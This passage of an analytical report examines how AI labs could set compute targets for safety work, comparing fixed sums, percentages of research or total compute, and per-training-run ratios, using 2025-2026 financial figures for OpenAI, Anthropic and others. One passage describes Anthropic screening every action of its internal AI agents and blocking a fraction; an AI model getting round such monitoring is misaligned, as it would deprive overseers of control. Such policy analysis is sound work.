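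A trial in the spring of 2026 that might have made OpenAI's internal records public gave the lawyers little reason to argue over how the company divided its chips. Elon Musk, OpenAI's main funder in its early years as a nonprofit, claimed that the company had violated its charitable mission. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reported.

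The testimony closest to the subject came from Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on AI safety. She left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI disbanded two of its safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Her testimony is about the teams' existence, not their compute, and it does not give a clear date for the end of Superalignment. The Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that she learned only at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the team. Kahn's date of May 2024 is more reliable, because he reported it within days and Engadget also dates OpenAI's own admission to May.

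KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. The trial exhibits may contain compute records that the press did not report. If they don't, the New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent remains the best figure for the share of compute the team received.

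## What does fast growth do to a percentage and to a fixed sum?

OpenAI has grown faster than the lab in the illustration of its promise, which tripled its capacity every year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The promise was based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and nobody outside the company knows how much that was. If it was 100,000 chips, the promised fifth was 20,000. Those chips would have made up 5 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025, even if the company had kept all of them running for safety research.

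### How fast spending and capacity are growing

The largest figures in the news are for capital spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance collected at the end of October in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January their plans totaled about $640 billion. A Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, puts their spending for the first nine months of 2026 at $496.7 billion, up 93 percent from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Fitzgerald's total for those months is higher, over $515 billion, partly because he counts equipment that Amazon leases. He thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely.

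The labs' own compute bills are much smaller but have grown faster. Anthropic spent about $1.39 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2025 and about $5.56 billion a year later, four times as much. Both figures are its revenue divided by its revenue per dollar of compute. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives both inputs for the later quarter, revenue of $11.555 billion and a ratio of 2.08.

Anthropic spent an estimated $1.39 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2025. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* gives revenue of $1.163 billion and compute spending of $2.33 billion for the first half of that year. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* puts second-quarter revenue at $787 million, which leaves $376 million for the first quarter. Tom's Hardware gives first-quarter revenue of $0.40 per compute dollar, so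 compute cost about $0.94 billion that quarter. Subtracting this from the first-half compute total gives the second-quarter estimate.

The bill reached $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 4.8 times the figure a year earlier. The increase over nine months was 329 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its data centers to draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year, somewhat slower than before.

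### Why capital spending is not a lab's budget

A safety spending target of one percent of the $720 billion that the technology companies invest in AI would be $7.2 billion, which is more than Anthropic's whole compute bill for the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at $9.7 billion, with about $4.1 billion spent on research compute, $2.7 billion on inference compute, and the rest on staff and other costs. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each had expenses of a little over $300 million, MiniMax over nine months and Z.ai over six.

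Most of the equipment bought with capital spending probably doesn't serve the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. Epoch calls these estimates tentative, mainly because Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose the ads and posts people see.

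One company can also own chips that another uses. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in its Colossus data centers in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. xAI has rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The cost of building it is part of SpaceX's capital spending and the rent is part of Anthropic's compute bill, so a safety target based on both capital spending and compute bills would count the same chips twice.

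Timing is a further problem, because the equipment stays in use for years. Google puts about 65 percent of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into data centers, which last seven to 40 years. This year's capital spending is therefore a better guide to the compute that labs will rent in the next few years than to what they use now.

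Capital spending also grows more slowly than the labs do. If capital spending rises 84 percent a year, as it did in the third quarter, and a lab's compute quadruples each year, a safety fund set at a fixed percentage of capital spending will shrink by more than half each year relative to that lab's compute.

### How a fixed sum shrinks

Suppose that a lab's compute doubles every d months. If it has K(0) today, then after t months it has

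K(t) = K(0) × 2^(t/d)

A fixed sum A starts out as a share s0 = A ÷ K(0) of the lab's compute. Its share after t months is

s(t) = A ÷ K(t) = s0 × 2^(−t/d)

If AI investment doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year, so a fixed sum equal to 20 percent of it today will equal 5 percent after one year and 1.25 percent after two.

Solving the formula for time gives t = d × log2(s0 ÷ s1), the number of months until the share falls from s0 to s1. A fall from 20 percent to 1 percent takes 4.3 doublings, or 26 months at the same speed. A larger promise therefore delays the fall only a little. A lab that promises 40 percent instead of 20 pays twice as much, but its share falls to any given level only six months later.

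The table applies the formula to the growth rates above. It assumes that each rate continues, which is a strong assumption over four years.

| Growth rate | Per year | Doubling time | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four companies, third quarter of 2026 | 1.84 times | 13.6 months | 10.9% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2025 to 2026 | 3 times | 7.6 months | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.25% |
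| OpenAI's capacity, 2023 to 2025 | 4 times | 6 months | 5% | 1.25% | 0.08% |
| Anthropic's compute expense, third quarter of 2026 | 4.8 times | 5.3 months | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

Nvidia's gift to British researchers has already shrunk relative to Anthropic's spending on compute. The yearly amount would have covered about a day of that spending in the first half of 2026, but only about 11 hours in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $107 million a day. This drop came before Nvidia announced the gift, which has five years to run.

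A percentage target can also lag if the lab measures its base too rarely. Suppose a lab measures its compute every January and gives safety researchers 20 percent of that amount for the whole year. If compute quadruples by December, average compute over the year is 2.16 times the January level, so the researchers get only about 9 percent of what the lab uses. If the lab measures every quarter, they get about 17 percent. The gap comes from growth between measurements, so it would be small for a lab growing 10 percent a year.

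The table is reliable only for as long as labs keep growing this fast, and Epoch AI doubts that they can do so for many years. In its illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's total triples. They would then have about 80 percent of the total within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry builds data centers, and quadrupling the world's capacity every year would mean more than doubling capital spending annually from about $1 trillion.

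Anthropic's contracts support the same view. According to Sacra, the company owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026 and $447.5 billion in total before 2031. Its third-quarter compute bill comes to about $39 billion a year, so the contracts imply 1.8 times that in the first year and an average of about $116 billion a year from then through 2030. Even if Anthropic pays only what it already owes, a fixed annual sum equal to 20 percent of today's bill will equal about 11 percent of the bill in the first year and an average of 7 percent in the following years. Slower growth spreads the decline over more years, but the fixed sum still loses about two thirds of its share.

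### Dollars, chip-hours and operations

So far a fixed sum could be money or compute. The two behave differently because the price of compute changes.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. A fixed sum in dollars therefore buys about 30 percent more operations every year, and at that rate the last year of Nvidia's five-year gift would buy almost three times as many as the first. The same trend lets a lab's capacity grow faster than its spending. OpenAI plans to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Epoch AI expects its capacity to grow about fourfold. With that growth, a safety budget that started the year at 20 percent of OpenAI's compute spending would fall to 6.7 percent if it were fixed in dollars and to 5 percent if it were fixed in operations.

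Rising prices can also reduce the compute a fixed sum buys for a safety team. By May 2026 the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent that year, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. Starting from $2 an hour, that rise would cut Nvidia's yearly gift from 25 million chip-hours to 19 million. Anthropic also bought much of its compute at short notice, for which it pays more. In its amended filing for a stock market listing, the company attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to two items. The larger is "$5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments", as quoted by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That was half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic expects to replace this compute with cheaper capacity from its own data centers, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth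 slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

When the price of compute rises, a safety team with a fixed dollar budget gets fewer chip-hours. If the team gets a percentage of the compute bill instead, its budget rises with the price and its share of the chips stays about the same. A promise of a fixed number of chip-hours also protects the team from price rises, but its share still shrinks as total compute grows. This is a reason to ask for a percentage, or for compute itself, when prices are unstable.

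Anthropic's more expensive compute also means its bill grew faster than its capacity. The bill grew by 77 percent between the two quarters, but capacity grew by only about 47 percent if short-term compute cost 50 percent more than the rest and Anthropic bought none in the second quarter. Both conditions are guesses, and Anthropic hasn't published how much extra it pays for short-term compute.

### What happens when compute shrinks

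A percentage target looks better than a fixed sum during growth and worse during a contraction. If compute halves, a percentage target halves the amount safety researchers receive, while a fixed sum stays the same and its share of the total doubles.

xAI offers a rough example. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Colossus 1, which it has since rented to Anthropic, contains about 300,000. Suppose the lab had 650,000 and a target of 10 percent. Its safety researchers would have had 65,000 chips before the deal and 35,000 after it. A fixed sum of 65,000 chips would have survived the deal and become 19 percent of what was left. xAI also planned to expand its other data center to about 1.4 million, so the drop was probably brief, but an experiment that needed 65,000 chips in the meantime would have had to stop.

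A wider contraction is possible. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing, fell more than 30 percent in October 2026 as investors worried about debt, according to NDTV Profit. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter. Microsoft cut its planned capital spending by $5 billion, though the cause was late deliveries rather than weak demand.

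Even so, a lab's compute bill might not fall quickly if its customers left. Tom's Hardware reports that, under some of its largest contracts, Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. In a downturn, the amount due under a percentage of the compute bill would therefore hold up for years, while the amount due under a percentage of revenue would drop at once.

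The large contract with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that includes xAI, is an exception. From early 2027 Anthropic can leave it on 90 days' notice, and it will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers the full capacity. If Anthropic left at that point, a 10 percent target would fall by about $310 million a month.

In a contraction, a fixed sum takes up a growing share of the budget just when a company has the least money to spare, and executives who are cutting everything else will be tempted to cut it too. So it protects safety spending better than a percentage does only if something outside the company's control holds it in place, such as a contract with a university or money already paid into a separate fund.

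### When a percentage follows the need

A steady share or a steady amount is useful only if it brings the target close to the need, meaning the amount of safety compute that would turn out to be right. Nobody knows in advance what that amount is or exactly how much compute the lab will have, but we can still use a little statistics to judge in general terms whether a target is likely to come close.

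The need N and the base B are both uncertain when the lab sets its target. We measure each one's uncertainty relative to its size by its coefficient of variation, v(N) or v(B), which is its standard deviation divided by its average. The correlation between need and base, ρ, is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. We assume squared losses, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad.

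The best fixed sum under this assumption is the average need. It misses by however much N differs from its average, so its expected loss, measured in units of the average need squared, is

fixed sum: v(N)²

For the percentage, take the share that is right on average, which is the average need divided by the average base. The target then moves whenever the base moves, and its expected loss is

percentage: v(B)² − 2 × ρ × v(B) × v(N) + v(N)²

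The last term is the same in both lines. The percentage adds a loss of v(B)², because it moves with every surprise in the base, and saves 2 × ρ × v(B) × v(N), because some of those surprises also change the need. The saving is larger when

v(B) < 2 × ρ × v(N)

A percentage beats a fixed sum if the base's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) is less than twice the need's coefficient of variation multiplied by the correlation between the base and the need. If the base's coefficient of variation is more than twice the need's, a fixed sum is better even when the two are perfectly correlated.

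If the invented lab's 100 units of compute are equally likely to double every year for two years or to quadruple every year for two years, it will end up with 400 or 1,600 units, an average of 1,000 with a coefficient of variation of 0.6. If it is also equally likely to need 60 or 140 units for safety, its average need is 100, with a coefficient of variation of 0.4. A fixed sum of 100 units always misses the need by 40, so its squared loss is 1,600. A target of 10 percent provides 40 or 160 units. It misses by 20 when compute and need are both low or both high, and by 100 when one is low and the other high.

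| Correlation | Chance that base and need match | Right-hand side, 2 × ρ × 0.4 | Loss, 10 percent | Loss, fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.64, above 0.6 | 1,360 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.40, below 0.6 | 2,800 | 1,600 |

The percentage does slightly better than the fixed sum at a correlation of 0.8, equally well at 0.75, and much worse at 0.5. Most of the loss comes from rare mismatches. In one, the lab grows slowly but turns out to need a great deal of safety work, and a 10 percent target leaves it 100 units short.

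The lab can do slightly better than 10 percent. With a correlation of 0.8, a target of 8.8 percent lowers the expected loss to about 1,150, because a smaller share passes on less of the uncertainty in the base. With a correlation of 0.5, the fixed sum still has a lower expected loss than a percentage adjusted in the same way.

Squared losses treat too little and too much safety work as equally bad, though too little is arguably worse. Counting only the shortfalls halves every figure in the table, so the ranking in this example stays the same. The ranking might change if the need had a long tail, with a small chance of being ten times larger than expected.

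The comparison also favors fixed sums because the 100 units already allow for two years of expected growth, being ten times what 10 percent comes to today. Most real promises allow for no growth. If the lab promised 10 units, a tenth of its present compute, and never changed the figure, it would miss by 50 or 130 units, and its average squared loss would be 9,700, more than three times the worst result in the table. Most of the harm that growth does to fixed sums therefore comes from predictable growth, and a schedule of rising sums would avoid it. A percentage has the advantage only for growth that nobody predicted, and only if the need for safety work rises with compute, which is a separate question.

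Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Indexed Regulation*, worked out the same condition for pollution limits. They compared a fixed limit on emissions with one that moves with an index such as a country's GDP, and found that the indexed limit is better when the ratio of the two coefficients of variation, divided by the correlation, is below about two. When they applied this condition to carbon dioxide, indexing to GDP was better for about half of the 19 largest emitters, including the United States and China.

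China chose an indexed target in 2009, which suited its circumstances because nobody could tell how fast its economy would grow. It pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 percent from the 2005 level by 2020, and the government later reported a cut of 48.4 percent. Over those 15 years the economy grew to about 3.3 times its size, so total emissions rose by roughly 70 percent (3.3 × 0.516 ≈ 1.7) even though the country beat its target.

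Critics often hold that result against intensity targets, and fairly, since the climate responds to total emissions. In 2025 China added a target for 2035 that doesn't depend on GDP, a cut in net greenhouse gas emissions of 7 to 10 percent from their peak. Growth has the opposite effect on a percentage target for safety compute, because the target sets a minimum for something useful and growth raises the amount required. The danger is slow growth, when the required amount falls behind a need that may not have fallen.

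## A percentage of which compute?

A percentage target grows with a lab only if its base does. Total compute does by definition, but research compute can grow faster or slower, depending on how the lab divides its chips between developing models and running them. That division has shifted a lot at both OpenAI and Anthropic, in opposite directions.

### How the same rule can halve safety's share

Suppose a lab uses 60 units of compute for research and 40 for inference, and promises to spend 6 percent of its research compute on safety. That is 3.6 units, or 3.6 percent of the total. The lab's compute then quadruples to 400 units, and inference grows to 70 percent of it. Research now gets 120 units, so 6 percent is 7.2 units, or 1.8 percent of the total. The lab has kept its promise and doubled its safety compute, but safety's share of total compute has halved.

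If K is total compute, R is the fraction of it that goes to research and s is the promised percentage of research compute, the lab owes

S = s × R × K

so between two dates the amount changes by

S(1) ÷ S(0) = (K(1) ÷ K(0)) × (R(1) ÷ R(0)) = 4 × (0.30 ÷ 0.60) = 2

The required amount can fall even as the lab grows. If total compute only doubled and research's share dropped from 60 to 25 percent, the requirement would fall from 3.6 units to 3.

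The table compares this rule with three others that would also have required 3.6 units at the start.

| Target | At the start (100 units) | After growth (400 units) | Share of all compute after growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of research compute | 3.6 | 7.2 | 1.8% |
| 3.6% of all compute | 3.6 | 14.4 | 3.6% |
| 9% of inference compute | 3.6 | 25.2 | 6.3% |
| Fixed sum | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.9% |

Each base fits a different idea of what safety work is for. Research compute makes sense if safety researchers have to keep pace with the people who build stronger models, and inference compute makes sense if most of the danger comes from how many people use a model. Total compute covers both, but a target based on it also rises when a lab gains customers for a model it has already studied.

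### Anthropic's accounts

The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving customers shrank between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware worked out the split from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to list its shares, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives the same totals. The regulator does not vouch for the accounts in such a filing, but they are better evidence than leaked figures because the company is legally liable for false statements in it.

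The last column of the table shows how large a safety budget of $72 million would have become if it had grown in step with each line. That starting budget is 6 percent of the research line in the first half of 2025. It is illustrative, because Anthropic's only published safety share is for July 2026.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth | $72 million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
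| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times | $277 million |
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times | $168 million |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times | $356 million |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times | about $1 billion |

The four budgets start out equal, and a year later the largest is six times the smallest. A percentage of research compute would have given safety researchers more than a percentage of all compute, which is the reverse of the invented example. A percentage of revenue would have given them by far the most, because Anthropic's sales grew much faster than its costs.

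Serving paying customers took at most 44 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 percent a year later. Gan puts the limit at 38 percent for the whole of 2025, so the fall seems to have been fairly steady. Cheaper serving explains part of it, and Anthropic's shortage of compute probably explains another part, because some customers could not buy as much as they wanted. If the capacity Anthropic has ordered goes to those customers, their share will rise again. The share may already have changed, because Mint's figure of $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026 implies that the third quarter brought in about as much as the first half.

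### Estimates for other labs

OpenAI moved the other way, putting about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates that Gan cites. A safety target of 10 percent of research compute would therefore have fallen from 7.5 percent of OpenAI's total to 5 percent. Because the company's capacity roughly quadrupled in that time, the compute set aside for safety would still have grown to about 2.7 times its 2024 amount.

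Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts research at about 60 percent of its compute spending. Epoch based the inference figure on press reports that Anthropic had a gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue, which left 60 percent as the cost of serving customers. It calls the estimate somewhat speculative because second-hand reports leave the exact accounting uncertain. The reported figures were projections made near the end of the year, so Epoch expects them to be close to the final ones.

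| Lab and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | Research and development | Epoch AI's estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Research and development | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Research and development | Press reports of projections |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers | Registration statement |
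| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers | Registration statement |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | Research and development | Listing documents |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | Research and development | Listing documents |

The two Chinese developers had few paying customers, so almost all the compute they bought counted as research. It would have made little difference to Z.ai whether a target applied to research compute or to all compute. The choice matters more as a lab gains customers.

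### Why the shares don't compare directly

The 60 and 62 percent figures for Anthropic in 2025 measure different things. Epoch's 60 percent covers research. The 62 percent is the share left after serving paying customers, as is the 73 percent for 2026. Both of those shares include free users, who accounted for at most $640 million, or 7 percent of the compute bill, in the first half of 2026. Excluding them leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use in 2026.

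Internal use is harder to take out. Anthropic's staff and AI agents run the company's own models all day. Its Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Mint. Much of this work helps to develop new models, so an accountant may reasonably book it as research, even though running finished models is inference. The 27 percent is therefore an upper limit for paying customers, and inference as a whole could take a much larger part of the total. A cloud provider that sorted Anthropic's jobs into training and inference would probably get a different split from the one in the accounts.

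A share of dollars can also differ from a share of chips. Suppose a lab serves its customers with 50 older chips that cost $2 an hour each, and does its research on 50 newer ones that cost $3. Research uses half of the chips and 60 percent of the money. It also uses more than half of the operations, because the newer chips are faster. A target of 10 percent of research compute would be 5 chips if measured in chips, or $15 an hour if measured in dollars, which would buy 5 of the newer chips or 7.5 of the older ones.

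Some inference on a lab's models doesn't appear in the lab's own compute figures. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud and runs them on its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that counting such chips would raise OpenAI's total compute by around 25 percent, and by at most 50 percent. If half of OpenAI's own compute goes to research, adding 25 percent more for inference would lower research's share to 40 percent. A lab that promised a percentage of "our compute" would have good reason to leave those chips out, since it earns money from them but doesn't control them. A lab could also reduce the total its percentage applies to by moving customers from its own service to a partner's.

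### Anthropic's 6 percent

One frontier lab, Anthropic, has published an estimate of how much of its compute goes to safety, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026). Safety work used about 6 percent of the company's AI research compute in a sample week in July, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the dates as 13 to 20 July.

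Gan describes the labels behind the estimate as "best-effort". Labeling meant separating safety jobs from other research jobs, and many jobs serve both purposes. Soni reports that Anthropic counted work as capability when it advanced safety and capability equally, and that the company therefore considers its figures conservative. This rule could greatly affect the estimate. If the safety share were 6 percent under this rule and 4 of every 100 units of research compute served both purposes equally, splitting those units evenly would raise the share to 8 percent, and counting them all as safety would raise it to 10.

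The base leaves out the compute that serves customers, so the 6 percent probably doesn't include filters on customers' requests. If the July week was typical of the first half of 2026, and if research compute was about 66 percent of the total, safety research took roughly 4 percent of all of Anthropic's compute, or about $360 million over the six months. This 4 percent is the figure to compare with the AI Futures Project's proposed minimum of 25 percent, which applies to all compute. The 6 percent is more comparable to the third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked for. It is less than a fifth of that share, though they defined safety work more broadly and their base also includes salaries.

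A single week is a small sample. If a lab moves 15 units of compute from serving customers to a large training run for a few days, its research compute rises from 60 units to 75. A safety team that still uses 3.6 units then falls from 6 percent of research compute to 4.8 percent. A lab that knew in advance which week would count could also schedule its safety experiments for that week. An average over a year would avoid both problems. Anthropic plans to keep publishing such figures, which may show how unusual the July week was.

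Press accounts of the same post also disagree about what a second number, 12 percent, measures. Soni reports that 12 percent of the research AI carried out itself was on safety. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research used 12 percent of all research compute, which is not a measure of safety work. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary writes that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

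By Soni's account, Anthropic's AI systems use twice as large a share of their compute for safety as its research does overall, which would encourage people who expect AI to do much of the safety research. If EconoTimes is right, the 12 percent figure is no evidence of this. Soni's version is a little more likely, because Ghaffary also treats the 12 percent as a safety share, and both wrote within about a day of the announcement. But Ghaffary writes of computing resources in general instead of research compute, and of monitoring instead of safety research, much as people dropped the base date when they repeated OpenAI's promise. Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic uses up to 12 percent of all its chips for safety, three times the estimate above.

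Anthropic expects its figures to shift if labs agree to slow down together, so it does not present the 6 percent as a target. It has promised to give outsiders a figure they can track, but not to keep that figure above any minimum.

### Do filters on customers' traffic count?

Safety work also uses compute while finished models run. Many labs use classifiers, smaller models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block exchanges that look dangerous. Classifiers run for as long as customers use the service, so they can easily use more compute than a safety team's experiments.

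Anthropic's researchers have published how much compute their own filters use. They call the filters Constitutional Classifiers because they train them from a written set of rules. The first version, from early 2025, added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model it protected. The version they published in January 2026 adds about 1 percent, mainly because it checks every exchange using little compute and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

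Suppose the lab with 60 units of research and 40 of inference runs a filter on all traffic, and the 40 units include the filter. The filter adds 23.7 percent to the compute that inference would otherwise use, so it takes up 40 × 0.237 ÷ 1.237 = 7.7 units. The table shows both versions as the lab grows to 400 units.

| | Units at the start | Share of all compute | Units after growth | Share of all compute |
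|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research (6% of research compute) | 3.6 | 3.6% | 7.2 | 1.8% |
| Filter that adds 23.7% | 7.7 | 7.7% | 53.6 | 13.4% |
| Filter that adds 1% | 0.4 | 0.4% | 2.8 | 0.7% |

With the compute-heavy filter, the lab could report that safety work rose from 11.3 to 15.2 percent of its compute, even though the share for safety research halved. The increase would come entirely from having more customers.

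The more efficient filter creates the opposite problem. Suppose the lab has promised 10 percent of all its compute to safety and counts the filter. It meets the target at the start, when its safety compute with the old filter is 11.3 units. Installing the new filter cuts that to 4 units, so the lab misses the target by a wide margin, although its customers may be better protected. A target that counts filters would therefore penalize a lab for making them more efficient.

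There are good reasons to count filters anyway. They stop real attempts at misuse, they use computing power that the lab could otherwise sell, and Bengio and colleagues' definition of safety work includes defending against misuse. If only research counted, a lab might neglect its filters to make room for experiments. But a lab already has other reasons to keep its filters running, such as its reputation and the law. A filter also protects only while it runs. In Gan's model, safety compute builds knowledge that also lowers the risk from every later AI model, and a filter does that only to the extent that researchers learn from what it catches.

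It makes sense to report compute for safety research separately from compute for filters. A percentage of compute suits safety research because nobody can predict its results. Outsiders can test a filter directly by counting how many dangerous requests get past it and how many harmless ones it blocks, so they learn little more from knowing how much compute it uses.

Checks on a lab's own AI agents are harder to classify. Soni reports that Anthropic screens every action its agents take on its main internal platform before the action happens. In August, it made more than a billion of these decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000. This screening is inference that protects the company from its own models while they do research, so it could count as research compute, inference compute or safety work. If Ghaffary's phrase "safety monitoring" is accurate, the 6 percent may include some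 of it. Such monitoring will grow with the number of agents, so if it counts as safety work, a lab's safety share could rise as the lab automates its research.

### One pool of chips

A target set as a percentage of research compute assumes that a lab has a separate stock of it. Anthropic has a single pool, and according to Gan it plans and assesses that pool as a whole rather than by workload. Its accounts therefore contain a reliable total, but somebody has to work out afterwards how much each use took. A percentage of all compute requires that calculation only for the safety work, while a percentage of research compute also requires it for the base, where the same errors can occur.

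With a shared pool, a lab can also reduce its obligation without anyone deciding to cut safety. If demand surges and the lab moves 20 of its 60 research units to customers, a target of 6 percent of research compute falls from 3.6 units to 2.4. A target of 3.6 percent of all compute stays at 3.6 units. Safety experiments would then make up 9 percent of the remaining research compute, and the 20 units moved to customers would all come from capability research.

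Whichever compute the percentage is based on, using some of it for safety has a cost that doesn't appear on the compute bill. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 from at most $2.38 billion of serving costs, or nearly $7 for each dollar. With customers waiting for capacity, moving a dollar of compute from customers to safety research could cost the company several dollars in sales. The $7 is an average, so the next customer might bring in less, and partner fees and marketing take part of it. Even so, a manager who divides up the pool every week will see a strong reason to keep safety jobs small. The cost would be different if the compute came from capability research instead. In Gan's model, whether customers or capability research should give it up depends partly on the research share.

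A lab's compute is also not uniform. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD, and hasn't published how much it has of each. Software written for one type often needs changes to run well on another. Gan reports a warning in the filing that if the company's needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated equipment poorly suited to them. A lab could give its safety researchers the promised percentage of chip-hours on hardware nobody else wanted. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got the company's oldest chips. Counting operations instead of chip-hours would correct for slow chips but not for unsuitable ones. A target that promised safety researchers the same mix of chips as other research staff would address both problems.

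## Can the target be tied to each training run?

A target tied to each training run avoids the argument over what belongs in research compute, because the lab's own systems can measure a single run. No lab has adopted such a target. Before training starts, the lab would register the run with whoever checks the target and state how much compute it plans to use. It would then count chip-hours or operations until the run ends. Compute equal to a set percentage of that total would have to go to safety work on the new model: testing it for dangerous abilities, studying its inner workings (interpretability research), and fixing the problems that turn up. The lab could not release the model until it had done that work.

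The main advantage of a run-linked target is that the compute goes to the model that creates the risk. A lab with a percentage target could spend its whole allocation on small, old models that are convenient to study. A run-linked target also falls due at a moment the lab cares about, so the lab can't put the work off for years. Customer demand doesn't affect the amount, since the base leaves out serving capacity. A ratio of 0.3 makes every training run 30 percent more expensive, which gives the lab a mild reason to train smaller models.

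### How large a ratio would be needed

Final runs take only a minority of research compute, so a safety target that is a large ratio of the final run can still be a small share of research compute, as Denain and Wu's figures for three companies show. The last two columns of the table give the ratios that would equal 6 percent of research compute, which is Anthropic's estimate of its safety share, and a third of research compute.

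| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Ratio equal to 6% | Ratio equal to a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 0.3 | 1.5 |

To give safety a third of its research compute, OpenAI would have had to spend three and a half times as much on the safety of its released models as on training them.

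The OpenAI row is an estimate. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion. If the research cost had been spread over three years, final runs would have taken 8 percent. The cost of the largest run, GPT-4.5, is also uncertain. Epoch's ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends together give about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion, though the three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

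The same ratio would also weigh more heavily on MiniMax than on OpenAI. Denain and Wu suggest this is because a company behind the frontier can learn from others what works and skip many experiments, so more of its research compute goes to final runs. They don't put much weight on this explanation, because Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern and MiniMax's share of compute for final runs drops to about 12 percent without its video models. If they are right, though, a run-linked target would require proportionally the least from the labs that explore the most new ground.

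### What safety work on a model has cost

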